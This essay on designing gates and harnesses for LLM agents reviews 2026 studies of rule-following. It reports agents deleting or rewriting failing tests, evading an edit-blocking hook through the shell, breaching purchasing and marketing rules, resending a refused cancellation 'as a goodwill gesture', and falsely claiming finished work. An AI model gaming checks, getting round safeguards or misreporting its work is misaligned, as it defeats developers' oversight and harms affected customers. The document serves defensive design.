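If a coding agent's run ends when all tests pass, the agent can end it by fixing the bug, deleting the failing test, or changing the answer the test expects. An agent that deletes or changes a test isn't necessarily trying to cheat. It may have concluded that the test was wrong, and sometimes it will be right.

The same weakness exists wherever the agent can write to the data that the check reads. If the invoice agent can set an invoice to "paid" in the company's records, the check has to query the payment service instead.

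Anthropic gives an example of a hook that blocks edits to a list of protected files and tells Claude why. A developer could add the tests to that list. However, an agent with command-line access can change a file without using the edit tool, so blocking that tool alone may not be enough. Anthropic recommends a different kind of hook for reacting to any change to a file, including one made through a shell command.

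It is safer to keep the official tests where the agent has no access and have the harness run them on a copy of the finished code. The harness should also compare the number of tests that ran with the expected number, since a run with no tests has no failures. The agent can still edit its own copy of the tests. When a change in the program's behaviour makes an old test wrong, the agent can propose a new version for a person to approve.

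Protected tests still check only what they cover. Anthropic's examples for `/goal` include splitting a large file into focused modules until each is under a size limit. An agent could meet the limit by cutting the file at arbitrary points. Code can measure the size of the modules, but a reviewer has to judge whether they are focused.

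## Telling an agent to stop compared with enforcing it

A developer who wants the finance email to go out only after all three customers have paid can write that rule in the prompt. The alternative is a gate, which is code between the model and its tools that refuses any action the current state doesn't permit. A gate is more work, and the argument that it is worth the trouble has four premises:

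1. An instruction makes an action less likely but can't exclude it.
2. Instructions lose force in a long run, or drop out of the context altogether.
3. A gate outside the model holds whatever the model outputs.
4. Code can work out from recorded state when to refuse an action or end the run.

Experiments from 2026 support this argument fairly well for charges, bookings and step counts, which can be checked against a record, but they are evidence against it when the gate has to interpret text.

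### What an instruction can't rule out

A language model picks its output from a probability distribution, and an instruction only changes the probabilities. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of an agent told never to email customer data without approval. The instruction makes such an email less likely but doesn't block it if the model requests it. Access permissions block actions, but they usually don't take into account what the agent did earlier. An agent with permission to read the customer database and send email can do one after the other, and that sequence may be what the company wants to forbid. A gate with a record of the run can allow emails until the agent reads the customer data and block them afterward.

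*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to loops. In its example, an agent has to fetch eight web pages and summarise each one. If the model chooses the next page every time, it may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. A `for` loop in ordinary code visits each page once, and the model only has to write the summaries.

If the model makes the right choice with probability p at every step, and its errors are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, that is 92% for eight steps but 37% for 100. With a better model, at p = 0.999, it is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. The formula is too pessimistic for agents that notice and correct their mistakes, but it is about right for mistakes such as a duplicate charge, because noticing the charge doesn't undo it.

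Qi and colleagues also built an agent that runs Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside a loop written in code. They report that it completed 86.8% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer work, in at most 15 steps each. The same model scores 72.1% with 100 steps on the public leaderboard. The two systems probably differ in more than what controls the loop, so the comparison can't show how much the loop contributed. The researchers accept that open-ended work, such as brainstorming, may go better when the model chooses the next step.

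An instruction doesn't always make an action less likely. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) gave two models 200 real security incidents from one organisation and had them propose a response from a list of five actions. Two of the actions, restoring a computer and isolating it from the network, needed approval first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke a rule in 36% of its plans when the prompt left the rules out, and in 87% when it included them. The same text reduced GPT-5.2's violations from 54% to 47%.

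The rules named the restricted actions, which may have made Claude more likely to propose them. An analyst was also going to review every plan, so a model could reasonably have listed a restoration to get it approved, and the scoring would still count that as a violation. The result is therefore better evidence that a rule can backfire than that the model was disobedient. Ordinary code then removed 466 unapproved actions from the plans, without removing any that the human analysts had taken in the same incident.

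### How much the wording matters

Some instructions work nearly every time. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose one of five printer toner suppliers. The two suppliers with an environmental certificate cost nearly twice as much as the others. When the prompt included a new rule that purchases over $1,000 required a certified supplier, ten models complied in every trial, and the other two in 96% and 83% of trials.

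When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B, while five other models still complied every time. Because an audit was unlikely, the expected cost of breaking the rule was lower than the extra cost of a certified supplier. Okamoto and colleagues conclude that mentioning the fine turned the prohibition into a price. Requests from managers and pressure from other employees also led to many violations.

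Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% for the worst model to 89.5% for the best. These averages include some versions of the prompt that stated only that a regulation existed, and others that stated it wasn't mandatory. Choosing a cheaper supplier under those prompts hardly counts as disobedience, so the averages understate how well the models follow a clear order.

A model that follows a rule in all of n independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 100 trials without a failure, the agent might still break the rule in about three of every hundred purchases.

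Leaving a rule out of the prompt is much worse than phrasing it badly. In Voroshilov's *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026), an agent at a simulated Hong Kong investment firm sends quarterly updates to clients. Only 14 of the 415 people in the firm's records are eligible, because recipients must be existing clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to receive marketing. During the day, a manager sends six messages asking the agent to reach more people but never permits it to relax a condition.

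The agent wrote to ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the prompt stated the three conditions, and in 13 of 15 when it stated only that the agent helps with client communications and quarterly reporting. The worst of those 13 runs reached 220 people. A single sentence therefore prevented most of the breaches, much as asking for "exactly once" reduced duplicates in Li's experiments. But marketing to people who haven't consented is a criminal offence in Hong Kong, so a firm could hardly accept breaches in 4 of 15 runs.

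### Four ways to give an agent the state of its task

In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared instructions with enforcement directly. They gave the same model the same projects and changed only how it received the record of finished work.

The agent runs a purchasing project for a simulated user. A brief lists the steps, usually 10 or 15, and their dependencies. Steps include selecting a supplier and obtaining an insurance certificate. Over 44 turns, the user requests steps out of order, cancels one and changes some dependencies. Each project contains traps, such as requests for steps that can't start yet and new mentions of steps the agent has already finished. The brief includes a warning that the agent should do each step once and repeat it only on an explicit order.

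Code tracks the project as a task-state machine, G = (V, E, σ, α). V is the set of steps. E ⊆ V × V contains the dependencies, so (u, v) in E means that step v requires step u. The function σ gives each step a status:

- cancelled, if the user has cancelled it
- done, if the agent has verifiably carried it out
- blocked, if a step that it requires isn't done
- to do, otherwise

When the user requests a step, the agent should carry it out exactly once if its status is "to do", or if it is finished and the user has just ordered the agent to repeat it. Otherwise, the agent should decline.

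To carry out a step, the agent writes a receipt, which is a line containing the step's code from the brief and a new work-order number from the user's request. The machine marks a step as done only when it finds a valid receipt, so the agent can't complete a step just by saying that the certificate has arrived.

Zhang and colleagues tested four versions. The table shows the share of 128 ten-step projects in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, made no mistakes. The model did not reason before each reply.

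| Version | What the agent receives | Projects without a mistake | With more lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The brief and the conversation | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Checklist | The same, plus an accurate list of every step's status | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Directives | The transcript, plus one line such as "already done" about the current request | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Enforcement | The directives, plus a gate that refuses any step the state forbids | 0.98 | 0.98 |

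A score of 0.38 makes the agent's typical reply seem worse than it is. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 97.8% of its turns right has a 38% chance of finishing 44 turns without a mistake.

An agent sometimes declined a request but quoted the code and the work-order number in its refusal, which the main scoring counts as carrying out the step. The last column shows the results under a lenient scoring that doesn't count these refusals. Under that scoring, the advantage of directives over the checklist falls from 29 points to 11, and the remaining difference between directives and enforcement is not statistically significant for this model.

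In one project, an agent ignored a rule it could see. It had obtained the insurance certificate at turn 15. At turn 20, the user mentioned the certificate again with a new work-order number but didn't ask for the step to be repeated. With only the transcript, the agent booked the step again. With the checklist, it noted that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist" but still booked it. With a directive, it confirmed that the work was finished and booked nothing.

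To find out why, the researchers replayed such moments many times. In 42 of the 52 cases where Qwen3-235B repeated the step, its reply never mentioned that the step was already done. The model confirmed that the step's prerequisites were complete and went ahead, as if the request were new. In 58 of its 103 repeats, the smaller Qwen3.6-35B first stated that the step was done, then wrote the booking line anyway. When this smaller model had to make a real tool call instead of writing a line of text, it repeated the step only 2% of the time, so the text format overstates how often it repeats steps.

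The agent succeeded more often with a ledger it wrote itself (0.70) than with the accurate checklist (0.55). Writing that a step is finished may influence the model more than reading that it is. But in 24 of the 26 cases where the agent repeated a step in the turn that mentioned it, its ledger already listed the step as done.

In software-release projects of 15 steps, the checklist gave no benefit (0.44, compared with 0.48 for the transcript), while directives reached 0.78 and enforcement 0.93.

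### Reasoning narrows the gap

Letting the model reason before each reply removed much of the gate's advantage. On ten-step projects, Qwen3-235B scored 0.80 with the transcript, 0.80 with the checklist, 0.88 with directives and 0.95 with the gate. On 15-step projects with more dependencies, the scores were 0.63, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.93, so the gate was no better than the directives. The gate and the directives did not differ significantly in any comparison.

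With only the transcript, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, made no mistakes in 32 projects when it reasoned and the brief stated the once-only rule. When the brief left out the rule, it succeeded in 16 of the same 32 projects. In this small sample, a strong model with a clear instruction did not need a gate for this kind of task, but 32 projects without a mistake are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9%.

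Directives also work better with stronger models. On the trap turns of the harder projects, Qwen3.6-35B followed them 85% of the time, Qwen3-235B 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 100%. The gate should therefore matter most for weaker models, and for actions where even a rare failure is unacceptable.

In a separate test, each step called a real tool that changed files. Qwen3-235B succeeded in 34% of 50 projects with the transcript, 62% with the checklist, 96% with directives and 98% with enforcement. The gate never refused a call, so all the improvement over the checklist came from telling the model, at the right moment, what the state implied.

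The gate is still useful. Zhang and colleagues also put a script behind it that tried to book every step the user mentioned, without any judgement. With a correct list of dependencies, the script made no mistakes, because the gate refused every forbidden booking. In this sense, a gate does work regardless of what the model outputs. A score of 0.98 therefore measures the quality of the gate's records, and we can learn little about the agent from it.

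### When the instruction is far away or gone

An instruction can disappear when the harness summarises the conversation, as Anthropic warns. Qi and colleagues make the same argument but don't measure how often it happens.

The replays of the purchasing projects come closer to measuring this, although they removed the record of an action, not an instruction. Qwen3-235B repeated a finished step in 21% of replies when it had the full history, 36% when the researchers rewrote its earlier receipt for that step as an ordinary sentence, and 79% when they deleted the receipt. Summarizing the history typically rewrites or deletes such receipts, so it can make an agent more likely to repeat a step even if the summary keeps every instruction.

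The researchers then replaced everything in the transcript except the brief and the last two exchanges with a memory system, which searches past exchanges and shows the agent those that look relevant. Across two such systems, 2 of 512 projects succeeded. Adding one of the systems to the full transcript, rather than replacing it, raised the success rate on ten-step projects from 0.38 to 0.67.

The directive's position also matters. Success fell from 0.84 to 0.39 when the researchers moved it from the latest user message to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, without changing its wording or timing. The model may give less weight to text far from the end of the context, or it may treat system and user messages differently. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

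The evidence that instructions gradually fade is weaker. Every purchasing project lasted 44 turns, so the study didn't test longer conversations. Voroshilov found breaches in 2 of 15 runs after three messages from the manager and in 4 of 15 after six, a difference that could easily be chance. In the supplier experiment, the agents' reasoning mentioned the rule in 96% of more than 6,000 violations, so in those cases they hadn't lost the instruction.

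Repeating an instruction can be enough to prevent violations. Voroshilov tested several additional controls separately, and each one prevented all unlawful emails. One blocked the search tool from returning ineligible people, and another only restated the agent's purpose in every turn. But each condition had about 15 runs, so the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

A step count kept by the harness stays correct however many times the harness summarises the conversation, because the count isn't part of the conversation.

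### What a gate can enforce in principle

A gate that can only refuse actions can stop a run from doing something but can't make it do anything. Zhang and colleagues cite theoretical papers by Fred Schneider (2000) and Jay Ligatti and colleagues (2005) for this limit. The theory rests on the difference between safety and liveness properties.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs after a finite number of steps, and nothing later in the run can repair it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite beginning of a run can still be continued in a way that satisfies it.

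"The run halts within 25 steps" is a safety property. A run violates it by starting step 26, so the gate blocks that step. "The run eventually finishes the task" is a liveness property. An agent that has achieved nothing in 10,000 steps might still finish at step 10,001, so the gate never detects a violation. Blocking the next step would only guarantee that the task stayed unfinished.

| Requirement for the invoice agent | Can a gate enforce it by refusing? |
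|---|---|
| The run takes at most 25 steps | Yes, it refuses step 26 |
| The agent requests at most one charge per invoice | Yes, it refuses the second request |
| The email goes out only after all payments | Yes, it refuses an early email |
| The harness records success only if the postcondition holds | Yes, it refuses to record success |
| Every customer eventually pays | No |
| Finance eventually receives the email | No |

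Enforcing a deadline in code guarantees that the run ends and gives the developer a correct record of whether it succeeded, but it doesn't guarantee success. For example, code can detect that the agent hasn't sent a required email by the end of step 25 and refuse step 26, but the email will still be unsent.

Across ten sets of purchasing-project runs with enforcement, Qwen3-235B failed to carry out a required step 68 times. In 35 cases, the gate's records wrongly listed the step as blocked. In 17, the agent declined to go ahead despite a directive to do so, which the gate could not have fixed by refusing an action. In the other 16, the agent wrote the wrong code or number.

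Even with a gate, an agent needs good instructions. When the researchers moved the directives to the system prompt, success with enforcement fell from 0.98 to 0.66 for Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects and from 0.97 to 0.26 for Qwen3.6-35B on the harder projects. The gate had the same records and still refused forbidden steps, but the agent left too many required steps undone.

Code can do more if it can also add actions. The program in *SOCpilot* can insert a missing mandatory step into a plan, although none of the 200 incidents triggered that rule. The invoice harness could send the email itself once all three charges had gone through, so the email would no longer depend on the model. Qi and colleagues recommend this approach wherever the developer knows the steps in advance.

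### Where the record settles the question

A gate works well for airline bookings because the booking record usually determines whether a change is allowed. The benchmark τ²-bench includes a simulated airline whose policy permits cancellation only under certain conditions, such as within 24 hours of booking or with insurance. The booking system doesn't check those conditions, so an agent can cancel a ticket against the rules and receive an ordinary confirmation.

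Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of one cheap agent's failures on these tasks were silent, meaning the database ended up wrong but no tool reported an error. They added four checks in ordinary code that read the database before each change. With GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, the success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

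Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a check blocked something. Success rose by 19 points on those tasks, while the 5-point change on the other 24 may be chance. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues haven't repeated that test and treat the result as suggestive.

The four checks differed greatly in quality. The one for cancellations refused 161 requests, all correctly, and accounts for almost the entire gain. Only 5% of another check's refusals were correct. An overall success rate can hide such a check, so a developer has to examine each check's refusals separately. If a check crashes, the system lets the action through so that a programming error doesn't block valid requests, but refusing may be safer for a payment.

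Zhang and colleagues tested the same airline with Qwen3-235B and compared a gate with two weaker measures. A model turned the written policy into 16 rules, which code applied. Every version of the agent also had the full policy in its prompt.

| Version | Tasks passed | Forbidden changes, in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 0.39 | 26 |
| Relevant state and rules shown after each look-up | 0.52 | 4 |
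| Warning first, but a repeated request goes through | 0.49 | 8 |
| Gate | 0.54 | 0 |

The gate scored 15 points higher than the prompt alone, with a 95% interval from 4 to 26. The three versions that use the rules are too close together to rank by tasks passed, but only the gate had no forbidden changes (last column).

In one run with warnings, a customer asked to cancel a ticket that didn't qualify and claimed another employee had promised the cancellation. The harness held back the cancellation and returned the rule. The agent acknowledged the rule, then repeated the request, saying "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture", and this time the cancellation went through. Agents repeated an identical request after 9 of 30 such warnings.

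The same gate had no measurable effect on Qwen3.6-35B, whose success went from 0.730 to 0.755, well within the range of chance. This smaller but newer model rarely attempted a forbidden change, and the gate's rules would have applied in only 3.5% of its runs, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. The smaller model's usual mistake was choosing the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details in an otherwise allowed request, which no eligibility rule can catch.

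Before installing a gate, a developer can estimate its benefit by replaying recorded runs and counting how often the rules would have blocked an action. If they would almost never have done so, the gate won't improve the success rate much, although it may still be worth having to prevent a rare but serious mistake. A gate also adds little where the tool already rejects invalid requests, as the benchmark's simulated shop does. In the benchmark's telephone-company tasks, 54% of Qwen3-235B's runs made changes that weren't part of the correct solution, often by turning on roaming. The account's state permitted all of these changes, so a gate that checks only state would have allowed them.

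### Where the gate has to guess

PM-Bench tests whether an agent remembers to do things at the right moment. The agent goes through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 tasks. Some tasks become due when a certain event appears in a short description, some at a certain time, and some when hidden information changes. No database field records whether an event in a description matches the one the agent was waiting for.

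Zhang and colleagues therefore used a matcher, a second call to the same model, to judge which tasks were due. One gate blocked any task that the matcher hadn't judged to be due. Another didn't use the matcher's judgement and blocked only tasks recorded as finished or cancelled. The scores below are averages over four runs. They combine the share of the agent's chosen tasks that were due with the share of due tasks that it chose.

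| Version | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Checklist | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directives | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Just showing the agent the record worked best with the larger model and tied for best with the smaller one. With Qwen3.6-35B, the matcher recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate enforced those mistakes and refused about 22 choices in each run, 17 of which were right. The agent did worse than it did with no help. All four runs used the same simulated week, so the exact scores may not carry over to other material.

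In this case, a model decided what to refuse and ordinary code carried out the refusal, so the decision wasn't really outside the model. Any gate that relies on a model to interpret a request has this weakness to some degree.

Even the purchasing projects needed a matcher to work out which step the user meant. When another model reworded the study's standard phrases, the matcher's accuracy fell only from 100% to about 98%, but success dropped from 1.00 to 0.78 with enforcement and from 0.92 to 0.58 with directives. The scores for the transcript and the checklist didn't change significantly. Most errors came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", which the matcher assigned to the wrong step. The gate then reported that step as finished or blocked, and the agent accepted this and left the work undone.

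Wrong records do similar damage. In tests that deliberately corrupted the gate's state, success with enforcement fell from 0.98 to 0.72 with an average of 0.8 errors per project, to 0.41 with 1.9, and to 0.06 with 6.5. A gate applies a wrong record every time, whereas an agent with a transcript might notice that the record looks wrong.

The invoice agent avoids most of this if its charging tool accepts only an invoice number, because the gate can then compare invoice numbers and doesn't need a matcher. A model or a person still has to judge whether a customer's email amounts to a cancellation, and the gate should treat that judgment as uncertain.

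### From a warning to a hard stop

A gate can respond to a violation without ending the run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) presents a language for rules about the order and content of tool calls. Each rule has its own severity, and a violation can lead to a log entry, a corrective message or a refusal. Before each call, code checks whether the call would definitely break a rule. A rule such as "every search must eventually be followed by a citation" is a liveness property, so the code can't tell whether it has been broken until the run is over.

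The experiment covered seven models on tasks that required between 2 and 50 tool calls in a prescribed order. A run's compliance score is the weighted fraction of rules it did not break. The baseline had no gate. Under "block-and-warn", the harness refused a violating call with a warning, but allowed it if the model resent it unchanged. Under "soft-block", which is stricter despite its name, the harness ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

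| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

The warning helped five of the seven models, while the other two, which already had the highest baseline scores, got worse. The models rarely insisted on a blocked call. Soft-block gave the lowest score for three models (four according to the paper's text) and the highest for one. A run that ends early can't satisfy the rules about its later steps, so the stop itself accounts for part of the low scores under soft-block. The tools only did arithmetic, so a wrongly permitted call did no harm. The stricter setting would look better if the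 tools made payments.

The right response depends on how certain the violation is and how much harm it would do. For the invoice agent, a developer might choose these:

| Response | When the harness uses it |
|---|---|
| Record it | The agent reads the same contract twice |
| Warn, then allow a repeat | The agent is about to charge a customer without having opened the contract |
| Refuse | The agent requests a second charge for an invoice that the customer has paid |
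| Hold for a person | The agent wants to retry a charge whose outcome is unknown and which has no idempotency key |
| End the run | The agent has used all its steps |

The model has to learn of a refusal in the same turn. In the purchasing projects, the gate at first reported a refused booking only in the next turn, and Qwen3.6-35B told the user that the work was complete in 70 of 86 replies after a refusal. When the gate reported the refusal in the same turn, the model made this false claim in none of 89 replies, and the success rate stayed the same.

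Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping an agent halfway through a transaction may leave a system in an inconsistent state, for instance if a charge is still on its way to the payment service. The harness should therefore block new actions, wait for any outstanding reply or its timeout, save the result and then stop.
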